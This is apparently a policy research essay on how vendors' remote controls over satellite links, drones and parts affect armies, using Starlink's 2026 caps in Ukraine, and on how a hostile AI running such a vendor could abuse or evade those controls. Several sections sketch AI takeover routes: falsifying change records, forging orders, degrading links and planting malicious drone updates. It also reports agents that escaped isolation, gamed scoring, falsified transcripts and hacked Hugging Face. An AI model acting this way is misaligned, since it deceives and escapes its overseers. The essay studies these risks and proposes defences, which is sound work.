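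Autonomous drones still need chips and cameras, often from foreign companies. A supplier that stopped selling these would slow production over months, but the drones already built would keep working. The greater drawback may be that users lose some of their own control, since a pilot with no link to the drone cannot call off an attack after noticing civilians near the target.

### Whether a contract would have protected Ukraine

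A contract could require a vendor to give notice before changing a service, guarantee a certain level of supply, or place its source code in escrow, where an independent party holds the code and gives it to the customer if the vendor stops supporting the product. These clauses cost little to write, although a vendor may charge more for accepting them. How much they would have helped Ukraine depends on whether SpaceX acted alone or on Washington's orders.

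| Clause | If SpaceX acted alone | If Washington gave the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice | SpaceX would be in breach, unless its terms allowed immediate limits | Washington could waive the notice if the contract was its own |
| Guaranteed speed and coverage | Whoever signed the contract could claim compensation | Ukraine would be asking Washington to enforce the guarantee against itself |
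| Code in escrow | No use without the satellites | No use without the satellites |
| Access to SpaceX's record of changes | Would probably show who made the change | Might show the order, unless it was secret |

Ukraine's legal position was weak because one government used the service, another signed the contract and a third paid for it. Germany funds the current Starshield contract, according to sources cited by Militarnyi, but Ukrainian diplomats describe it as a contract with the United States. Germany could complain that it was not getting what it paid for, but perhaps only the United States could enforce the terms. Kubilius warned of commercial rather than legal consequences, saying that Starlink could lose trust if it broke contracts that European countries paid for.

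A direct contract between Kyiv and SpaceX would have been better, but it would not have bound the US government. Contracts often excuse a company that stops work because its government ordered it to. When Washington sells arms directly, its standard terms for foreign military sales let it suspend or cancel undelivered goods and services in unusual circumstances when the national interest requires it. Some allies have agreed with the Pentagon to prioritise each other's urgent defence orders, but these agreements are not legally binding.

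None of the usual contract clauses would have stopped a White House order in October. Access to the record of changes would probably have helped most, because Ukraine spent weeks unable to prove who was responsible. Congress could do more by passing a law that forbids the government to restrict service to an ally without a written, published order, but the president could veto the bill.

Escrow is more useful for products that a customer can run without the supplier, such as maintenance software or an AI model. The code or weights must be in the customer's country before a dispute begins, because an American escrow agent would also have to obey American export law. The customer would still need suitable computers and people who understand the code.

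### Why suppliers keep control

A supplier may need remote control over its product to keep the enemy from using it. The first speed limits on Starlink were meant to help Ukraine by stopping Russian drones (Meduza, *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink*, 2026). OneWeb or a future Ukrainian network would need similar controls, because Russia would capture or smuggle some of those terminals too. It is therefore in Ukraine's interest to have its own control over a network rather than to use one that nobody can restrict.

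Export controls let a government act before and after delivery to stop a buyer from reselling a weapon, copying its technology or using it in ways the buyer had promised not to. A government that gave up all influence after delivery would probably sell fewer advanced weapons, or sell weaker versions.

Vendors may also have legal or moral reasons to refuse a use. Microsoft could stop providing storage for mass surveillance of Palestinians only because it still controlled the service. A guarantee of uninterrupted supply, with no exception for unlawful use, would have prevented it from doing so. But the same discretion let Musk decide whether Ukraine could use Starlink near Crimea. A contract can narrow this discretion by listing forbidden uses and requiring the vendor to give reasons for a refusal, though an army will rarely want to share enough about its operations for the vendor to check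 whether a use is forbidden.

The main restraint on suppliers is the fear of losing customers. Eutelsat's shares rose sharply on 14 October as investors bet that European companies would gain from the dispute. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace, told Reuters that users everywhere had learned not to rely on a single service that somebody could switch off. In November Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said Washington knew that European countries were "simply not able to protect our citizens" without the satellites, according to Cook.

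Frederiksen's remark also explains why this restraint is weak in the short term. Customers with no alternative have to keep using the service, even after the supplier restricts it. SpaceX may lose European business in the 2030s, but in December 2026 it was earning money by launching its main European competitor's satellites. It also had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon, Starshield's biggest customer, than by angering Kyiv.

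Fighter manufacturers have particular reason to worry about lost sales. Countries choosing a jet in 2026 can compare several models and expect to depend on their choice for decades, so doubts about American support can affect a purchase immediately. But the threat of a lost sale helps only countries that have not yet bought a jet.

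## What an AI running a vendor's systems could do with these controls

The prospect of lost sales and lawsuits restrains the people who run a vendor, but it would matter less to a hostile AI, meaning one that pursues its own ends against the people meant to control it. Nobody has reported such an AI running a military supplier. If one did, it could use the controls that the company's staff use now, and the harm would depend on what the company supplies and how much authority the AI had.

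### Advising, operating and controlling

Suppose a satellite company uses AI to help manage its network near a front line. An advising AI can recommend a new speed limit for terminals, but an engineer has to set it. An operating AI can set the limit itself, using permissions that staff can withdraw. A controlling AI has displaced the people in charge, who can no longer overrule it, perhaps because it has locked them out or because everyone else mistakes its instructions for theirs.

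An AI that only advises can still do harm if staff trust it too much. An engineer who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each, so in practice the AI is close to operating the network. The AI could also give a false but plausible reason for a recommendation. For example, it might describe a new speed limit as a defence against Russian drones, which staff could easily believe because the limit of January 2026 had that purpose.

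Staff who notice a problem with an operating AI can reverse the setting and take away the AI's permissions. Removing a controlling AI could mean shutting down the computers it runs on, which would also hurt customers. If Starlink works as SpaceX's patent describes, satellites get their schedules only five to ten minutes ahead, so switching off the control software would soon disconnect everyone. To avoid that, the company would need a clean copy of the software ready to run on other computers.

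How long staff would take to stop the AI also determines which controls are useful to it. An AI that staff would stop within a day could do serious harm by cutting satellite links but almost none by withholding spare parts. In the earlier example of a 40-jet air force, a month without new parts would not reduce the number of F-35s able to fly. Withholding parts would therefore be useful only to an AI that could stay hidden or in charge for months.

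### What AI does at Starlink

SpaceX is the first vendor to check because it also develops AI. According to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, effective 2 February 2026. Musk's shares let him decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. He therefore controls both an AI developer and a network of about 9,600 satellites that armies depend on.

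The documented uses of AI at Starlink are in customer service. ISPreview (2026) reported that by January 2026 a Grok chatbot was answering support questions on Starlink's website. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Grok Is Taking Over Starlink Support* (2026) quotes the company as saying in August that Grok resolved more than 15,000 support and sales calls a day. Grok also diagnoses hardware faults, ships replacements and fills more than 3,000 orders a week. It is already an operating AI in a small way, since it sends out equipment, but that is far from changing an army's speed limit.

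Much of the network runs automatically too. The satellites detect possible collisions themselves using American military tracking data, according to eoPortal, and a central controller assigns satellites to terminals every 15 seconds. Ordinary software with fixed rules can do both jobs without being able to form its own plans. Staff do move between Starlink and xAI, though this is not evidence that Grok runs satellites. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that a Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, took over a team that trains Grok.

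SpaceX could give AI a larger role. Its prospectus describes Macrohard, a platform it is developing with Tesla, whose agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) should be "capable of fully emulating digital workflows". If SpaceX used such agents for its own network operations, they could be operating AIs in the sense used here. Outsiders cannot rule out that it already does something similar, because the company keeps so much about Starlink secret.

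### The five inputs

An AI at one vendor would gain only that vendor's controls. Governments hold several of the most powerful controls. The US Space Force runs GPS, governments issue most military keys, and government satellites provide missile warnings. A US Air Force unit also produces the F-35 mission data for most foreign customers. The times below are rough estimates.

| Input | What a vendor's AI could deny | Time to effect | Could it also command a weapon? |
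|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Service to one terminal, one army or a whole region | Seconds | Only a drone that accepts orders without checking that they come from its pilot |
| Navigation signal | Little, unless the vendor's software runs the satellites | Months, through software delivered earlier | No, but false signals could push it off course |
| Data | Commercial pictures, and help with radar files | Minutes for pictures, months for radar files | No, but false data could mislead its crew |
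| Software and keys | Updates and technical help | Weeks to months | Possibly, if the weapon can act by itself and installs a malicious update |
| Parts and repair | Orders, shipments and maintenance records | Months, or hours for a false safety warning | No |

An AI that controlled a satellite link could degrade it without cutting it off, for example by adding half a second of delay to the video from an interceptor drone. At 400 km/h the drone covers about 56 metres in that time, so its pilot would miss more often. The pilot might blame congestion or jamming. Small, irregular faults would do less damage than a full cut-off, but they could continue for longer before anyone investigated.

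A navigation attack would be harder for a vendor's AI to start, because the AI would probably have to corrupt the satellites' software before delivery, and government testers might find the fault. The attack would also be easier to notice. A 100-nanosecond error in a GPS satellite's clock would make receivers misjudge their distance from it by 30 metres, but the Space Force monitors the signals, and readings from receivers around the world would conflict with those from other instruments.

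False maintenance records could ground aircraft much sooner than a shortage of parts would. If a manufacturer announced that a part might fail in flight, commanders would probably ground their jets within hours, because ignoring a real warning could kill pilots. An AI able to issue such notices could ground a fleet until engineers had inspected the part. A second false warning would work less well, because commanders would check the source first.

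Most of these controls can disable weapons without directing them at anyone. A fighter without parts stays on the ground, and a drone without a link usually crashes, lands or continues on its last course. An AI could still influence a war by denying service to only one army. The Starlink whitelist of February 2026 was selective in this way, though people had decided which side to cut off. Such an AI would need no weapons of its own if the army it favoured already had enough.

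### False data, malicious updates and drones flown over the link

An outsider who falsifies an army's data can influence what it attacks without controlling its weapons. For example, an AI at a satellite imagery company might add a missile launcher to a picture of an empty farmyard, which could lead the army to bomb the farm. Analysts often compare several sources, so a drone or another company's satellite could expose the fake. The danger is greatest when an army has one source and only minutes to decide, as it might with a moving launcher.

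A false entry in an F-35 mission data file could send a pilot within range of enemy missiles, but the AI would have to get it past the government laboratory that tests each file. The false entry also wouldn't give the AI control of the jet.

A malicious update could do more, but only through functions that the weapon's software controls. In a piloted fighter, it might disable the radar or show the pilot false information, but it could not make the jet fly itself to a new target unless the jet already had that ability. An autonomous drone already has software that steers it and may help choose its targets. Its vendor's AI might change that software so that the drone attacked its owners' vehicles in certain conditions. The change would have to get through testing, and if the drone flew without a connection, the AI would need to set those conditions in advance.

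Drones flown over a vendor's network are the most direct exception, because the pilot's orders pass through equipment the vendor controls. Starlink's terminals probably encrypt this traffic against eavesdroppers outside the network, but that may not protect it from SpaceX, which runs the other end. If the drone checks each order with its pilot's key, an AI running the vendor's systems can only delay or block real orders. Without that check, which the drone's makers might leave out to save time or money, the AI could in principle send orders of its own.

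Taking over an army's drones in this way would still be difficult. Ukraine uses many types, and their control formats may differ. Crews would see their drones turn away and could stop launching more. Even if the takeover succeeded, the AI would control only the drones already in the air, and only until their fuel or batteries ran out. Cutting the links to all the army's drones would be simpler and would disable far more of them.

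### Why people might not notice

The Starshield cap was a single setting, but it affected interceptors and strike drones along the whole front. An operating AI with permission to edit military accounts could do comparable damage without access to the drones themselves. An engineer or AI making such a change sees only a different number on a screen. Cook quotes the soldier Yehor on the "huge difference" between how such decisions look from a corporate office and at the front.

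The people who change a setting are often not the people who decided to change it. If the officials who spoke to Reuters about October were right, somebody at SpaceX carried out an instruction that originated in the White House. An AI that could imitate or alter such instructions could get staff to change the network even if it had no permission to do so itself. Staff used to secret orders might not ask for an explanation. Requiring two named officials to confirm every military restriction in person would make this much harder, but it would also slow a legitimate response to an enemy misusing the service.

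Outsiders could not tell a hostile change by an AI from a human order or a fault. SpaceX denied making any change in November, Altman could not verify Ukraine's account independently, and in December NATO still did not know who was responsible. Nothing suggests that an AI imposed the cap, and there is testimony about a human order in October. But if an AI had made the change and hidden it, SpaceX might have issued the same denial in good faith. Kyiv would have suspected Washington or Musk, as it did, and might have spent weeks negotiating with people who had not made the change.

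SpaceX's own engineers should have an easier time, because they can inspect the software and the record of changes. In July 2025 they restored service about two and a half hours after the control software failed. To keep a restriction in place, an AI would therefore have to deceive the engineers as well as the customers, for instance by falsifying the record.

### AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

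In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for the research groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

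The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but continued because others were doing it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents also entered OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

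The agents' attempts to falsify records matter most for a vendor. They learned to run one command while making it look as though they had run another. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained such false entries, though the entries they saw were small, easily noticed tests. The agents also altered some activity logs, but the investigators did not see them change the original records the transcripts came from. A vendor should therefore keep its record of network changes on a system that its AI cannot write to.

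Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The number of other incidents suggests that more warnings are likely, although a more capable AI might hide its actions better.

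However, the agents were not trying to sabotage anyone. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One agent used its access to Hugging Face but decided against deleting or restarting the company's systems because of "huge ethical risks". The agents were working on hacking tasks, which a satellite company would have little reason to give the AI that manages its network. The investigation was also limited, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

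The episode is better evidence of a more ordinary danger, that of an AI pursuing its assigned goal beyond the limits its users intended. A satellite company might tell the AI running its network to reduce breaches of its terms of service. If many of the terminals breaking the rules in a war zone were moving fast, the AI might slow every fast terminal there, including those on an ally's interceptors. The result would look much like the Starshield cap, but nobody would have ordered it and the AI would not be hostile.

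A vendor could limit what an AI running its systems can reach by separating its office computers from the systems that control satellites or sign weapon updates. The separation would have to cover customer accounts too. Ukraine's exemption from the speed limit seems to have been a feature of its accounts, so a company that protected only its satellites would still be vulnerable.

### Coups and AI takeover

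The closest published argument to this problem is about people using AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that one person or a very small group could use AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI-enabled coups*, explains that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, but a leader with capable enough AI could replace them. Forethought also warns that the head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass security tests and later turn on the state.

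The robots would make their supplier extremely powerful because it could command them, rather than because it could stop others from using them. The argument assumes that armed forces will buy large numbers of machines that can move and shoot without people, but most of the weapons described so far still need a crew or a remote pilot. Its strongest point is that testing is weak. Testers would probably miss very rare behaviour, as with new versions of Claude, and a secret loyalty might appear only during a coup. Inspecting how a company trains its models would probably help more than running extra tests on the finished robots.

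Forethought's premise about human cooperation also applies to denial, but less strongly. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they can see what they would be doing, but slowing an army's satellite links takes only a few engineers, who may know little about the consequences. Human refusal was therefore a weak check on this power before AI was involved, so an AI that replaced those engineers would remove a smaller safeguard than one that replaced an army.

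Disconnecting the units that opposed a coup would rarely be enough for it to succeed. The plotters would still need soldiers or robots of their own to occupy ministries and arrest people, and defenders in the capital could use rifles, ordinary radios and messengers, none of which a satellite company can switch off. A vendor's AI would help the plotters most by isolating distant forces that might otherwise come to the government's aid.

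*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), a discussion with a Forethought researcher, describes three routes to power: plotters might subvert existing armed forces, a private group might build its own, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Control of a satellite network fits the first route, and control of a robot factory would fit the second. SpaceX combines an AI developer with a military supplier under one shareholder, the kind of concentration Forethought worries about, though this is not evidence of what Musk intends. The US government's legal power over the company limits him, but it would not help if the government itself were behind the coup.

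A coup by people might also make it easier for an AI to take over. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. At a vendor, plotters could remove the engineers and approval rules that would otherwise stop an AI running the systems from taking control of them. A counterpoint in the same discussion was that if the AI seized a country and handed it to the plotters as ordered, that would be evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

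Arguments about takeover by AI itself often rely on control of production. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments let AI systems build a robot economy and new weapons, and the AI later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Disabling weapons already in service plays little part. The emphasis on production seems right, since an AI that wanted to hold power would need something to replace the people who run factories, power stations and the vendor's own network.

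Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject such scenarios, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations will not entrust important decisions to AI until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also expect monitoring and narrow permissions to keep people in charge. Starlink's use of Grok for customer support before anything more sensitive fits their account. But good telephone support is poor evidence of how an AI would behave if it controlled an army's communications links, and the Hugging Face attack shows that permissions can fail even at a company that specialises in AI.

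Armies may also reduce one of these dangers while increasing another. A drone that can find and follow its own target depends less on a satellite link, so an AI running the satellite network could do less to stop it. But the company that trains and updates the drone's software would have more influence over what it attacks. A hostile AI at that company would have to act before the drone took off, and if the drone had no link, its owners could not call it back.

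## Whether vendor cut-offs could stop a hostile AI

Vendors could use the same controls against a hostile AI. Suppose an AI took over the computers that direct an army's drones. It would need satellite links to fly them over long distances, recent pictures to find targets, parts to keep launching them and computers to run on. If the suppliers withheld these, its forces would gradually weaken. But this would work only if people still controlled the suppliers and the AI needed those particular ones. Staff would also have to identify its drones and cut them off before it did its damage or found a substitute.

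### What a hostile AI would need from people

In the broadest argument from dependence, the research group AI Impacts says that an AI that killed all humans would probably destroy itself too. People run the power plants and make replacement parts for the grid. AI chips last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' heads. An AI could learn this work, but it would have to practise before it could rely on its skills. AI Impacts thinks it would be easier to spot an AI practising chip manufacture than to tell whether it was lying about its goals.

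That is a good reason for a far-sighted AI not to wipe out its suppliers, but it has little bearing on a short war. If a data centre's 100,000 chips last six years on average and fail at a steady rate, it loses about 17,000 a year. Withholding new chips would therefore hardly weaken the AI in the first few months. Cutting off the electricity would stop the data centre once its generators ran out of fuel, but the AI might have copies elsewhere.

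People might also keep supplying the AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly hold power over the world while still relying on humans for important physical work, by manipulating or coercing them into doing it. AI Impacts thought this would be difficult because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills. That argument is convincing for the chip industry, which spans many countries, but less so for a satellite network. A network needs far fewer people, and they may not know whose orders they are following.

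Forecasts of how long AI will need people differ widely. Cotra thinks AI systems that could survive and multiply with no humans alive will more likely than not exist within ten years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee expects an AI in charge of everything would at first need tens of millions of people for jobs such as mining and repairing cables, while Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough. If Lee is right, a hostile AI would have great trouble coercing so many people at once, and some suppliers would probably refuse.

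### Finding the AI's drones and cutting them off in time

A cut-off is impossible if the AI has already locked people out of the vendor's systems, and it may fail even if the AI only helps to run them. For example, a vendor might use one copy of a model to manage its network and another to watch for misuse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if the same model writes, defends and tests software, all three stages share its blind spots. The monitoring copy could likewise miss a hostile change. Staff therefore need a way to cut off service without going through the AI, such as shutting down ground stations by hand. This would also disconnect friendly users.

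Ukraine's whitelist worked against Russian terminals because most of them were not on it, but an AI that seized an army's own drones would control terminals that were already on it. Staff could look for terminals that behaved oddly, but even a good test would also cut off friendly units. Suppose an army has 100,000 terminals and the AI controls 1,000. A test that catches 95% of the AI's terminals and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would cut off 950 hostile terminals and 1,980 friendly ones. Making soldiers re-register every terminal in person would be more accurate but take days.

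The AI's drones would be easier to identify if it had seized them through a malicious update to one model, because the vendor could block every drone of that model. RAND, an American research organisation, thinks this kind of takeover is possible and warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

Cutting a satellite link would take seconds, but deciding to cut it could take much longer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until a week later in the game's time.

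The players could not settle on a response until they knew who had attacked, because they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict with China if it was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but thought the US government was poorly equipped to do this. It would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad. Two-hour games cannot show how a real crisis would unfold, but the experienced officials who played them did not think the government had a workable plan.

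The harm to friendly forces could also delay a decision to cut off service. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may have the authority and the means to switch a system off, yet keep it running because it has no alternative. An army also fighting a human enemy would face an extreme form of this problem, because disconnecting the AI's drones by region would also disconnect the army's own interceptors.

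Vendor cut-offs would do far less harm than some of the alternatives. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined shutting down the whole internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and shielding might still protect many computers. Both methods could do more harm to people than to the AI. But Vermeer considered an AI that could survive without human maintainers, and vendors would have little to withhold from such an AI.

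A less capable AI could still find substitutes for some of what vendors cut off. For example, it could use autonomous attack drones, which would not need a satellite link. If it had 1,000 of them and launched 100 a day, it would run out in ten days unless it controlled a factory that made more. Vendors could shorten a long war by withholding parts from that factory, but this would not prevent the first 1,000 attacks.

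The AI could also pay people to open accounts for it, as Russians did to get terminals onto Ukraine's whitelist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and websites where people sell their labour. These checks would make false accounts harder to open but would not stop copies of the AI that had already spread to personal computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". Vendor cut-offs could help in the former if the AI still depended on services that people controlled.

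### One supplier or several

An army can limit the damage from a captured vendor by dividing its forces among several vendors. Nobody knows how likely a hostile AI is to capture any given vendor, but suppose the chance is 10%, regardless of what happens to the others. An army with one vendor would then have a 10% chance of losing everything.

If four suppliers each serve a quarter of the forces, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all the forces is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The chance of losing at least a quarter of them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The expected share lost is 10%, the same as with a single supplier, so adding suppliers replaces a small chance of total loss with a larger chance of partial loss.

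That is usually a good trade, because an army that loses a quarter of its drones can keep fighting. It could be a bad one if the AI could command the weapons it captured and even a few could cause a catastrophe. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* similarly warns that adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire, partly because a larger force is more likely to include a traitor. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also better withstand a traitor. Against three attackers, one traitor could decide the fight if there were five guards, but probably not if there were 20.

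The calculation also assumes that each supplier serves a separate part of the army. If every weapon needed all four companies, for instance one each for its link, data, software and parts, capturing any one of them could disable the whole army. The chance of losing everything would then be 34%, much higher than with a single supplier.

Suppliers that use the same software or AI model are not independent either, because one flaw could let a hostile AI capture all of them. The table keeps each supplier's risk at 10% but varies how much of it comes from a shared flaw.

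| Suppliers | Lose at least a quarter | Lose at least half | Lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four, independent | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Four, with a 1% chance that a shared flaw exposes all | 32% | 5% | 1% |
| Four, with a 5% chance that a shared flaw exposes all | 23% | 6% | 5% |
| Four that always fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes total loss about a hundred times more likely than it would be with independent suppliers. The expected loss is 10% in both cases, so an army that looked only at expected loss would miss the difference.

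Choosing suppliers that use different AI models may help less than it seems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with one another more than they agree with the correct answers, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies had more similar failures than two weaker models from the same company.

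These two studies disagree about whether changing companies helps, but both suggest that stronger models tend to make the same errors. They measured ordinary errors, not whether models would turn against their operators. Shared errors could leave four vendors' models open to the same trick, but a secret loyalty that one company trained into its model would probably not appear in its competitors' models.

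In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight of its AI suppliers to work on its classified networks, a step it said would prevent "AI vendor lock", according to Fudan University. Having several suppliers may protect America's allies less than it protects the Pentagon. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that the companies with the most advanced models are all in one or two jurisdictions. If an AI captured one American supplier, an ally with four would be safer than an ally with only that one, but Washington could still order all four to cut off service.

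### Getting every supplier to refuse

Having several suppliers also makes it harder to cut off a hostile user. Suppose the staff of each network have a 90% chance of refusing service to the AI's drones in time. If the drones can connect through only one network, the cut-off has a 90% chance of succeeding. If they can switch among four, the staff of all four must refuse, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 66%, assuming that each company decides independently. With ten networks, it falls to 35%.

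A vendor cut-off is more likely to stop a hostile AI if the equipment cannot connect to another vendor's network. Starlink terminals cannot connect to OneWeb, which makes it hard for Ukraine to change networks and would make it hard for an AI that had seized Ukrainian drones. An army that bought terminals able to use any network would lose this protection.

The AI would also be easier to stop because it would need several kinds of input, and completely withholding any essential one would be enough. If it needed three inputs and could get each from four suppliers, the chance of cutting off at least one input would be 96% on the same assumptions. The real chance would be lower in a short war, because withholding parts would take too long to have an effect.

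A government with legal power over all the suppliers could order them to stop at the same time. The concentration of AI companies in the United States exposes allies to American pressure, but it would make such a coordinated stop easier. A company in another country might still refuse, or might suspect that Washington had invented the AI threat to weaken a rival. Vermeer concludes that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis. Such plans could settle what evidence each supplier needs and who may ask it to act.

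### Who may cut off service

One safeguard would be to require two people to approve every cut-off. Armed forces already use a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, and Bunn notes that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. But either person could then block an urgently needed cut-off.

Requiring approval from any two of three people could reduce both problems. In the table, each person decides independently, with a 90% chance of approving a justified cut-off in time and a 5% chance of approving an unjustified one.

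| Approval needed | Justified cut-off goes ahead | Unjustified cut-off goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 5% |
| Both of two people | 81% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three people | 97% | 0.7% |

The three people would have to represent different organisations, or one corrupt superior could instruct them all. If they represented the vendor, the supplier state and the customer, the other two could still act after an AI had captured the customer's command systems. But under that arrangement, SpaceX and Washington could have outvoted Ukraine in October 2026. Replacing the supplier state with an allied government would protect Ukraine better, although Washington would probably not give up its vote.

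Requiring vendors to give advance notice involves a similar trade-off. It would have helped Ukraine before the October speed cap, but it would also give a hostile AI time to find another network. A vendor could promise notice for ordinary changes and allow emergency cut-offs without it. Those cut-offs would have to expire after an hour unless a second person approved them, though a military could still lose a battle in that time.

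Logs that the customer can read would make abuse easier to prove. Kyiv had no such record to check when SpaceX denied the November restrictions. A vendor could make the log hard to alter by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous one. Anyone who rewrote an old entry would have to change every later code, and a customer with its own copy would notice. The codes would not reveal a change to the service that the vendor never recorded. The log should also leave out how the vendor identified a hostile terminal, since an AI that read this could avoid being identified the same way again.

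The players in the RAND exercises wanted manual backups, and some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines. A switch that someone must press on the machine gives a remote attacker little to exploit, but nobody can reach it on a drone in flight. A remote switch could stop the drone, but it would have all the dangers of a kill switch, including the risk that an AI at the vendor might use it first. Manual backups are safer because soldiers could keep fighting with field telephones and hand-aimed guns after a network cut-off, and an AI without robots could not use that equipment.

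No published test shows whether these safeguards would work against an AI at a military vendor. Vendors could adapt a method Bunn describes from American nuclear sites, which stage mock attacks with non-lethal weapons and have addressed weaknesses that these exposed. A vendor could send its staff a mixture of genuine and forged cut-off orders for a test network, then measure how many forgeries they obeyed and how long they took to carry out the genuine orders. Like the guards in the mock attacks, staff who knew they were being tested might be more careful than usual.
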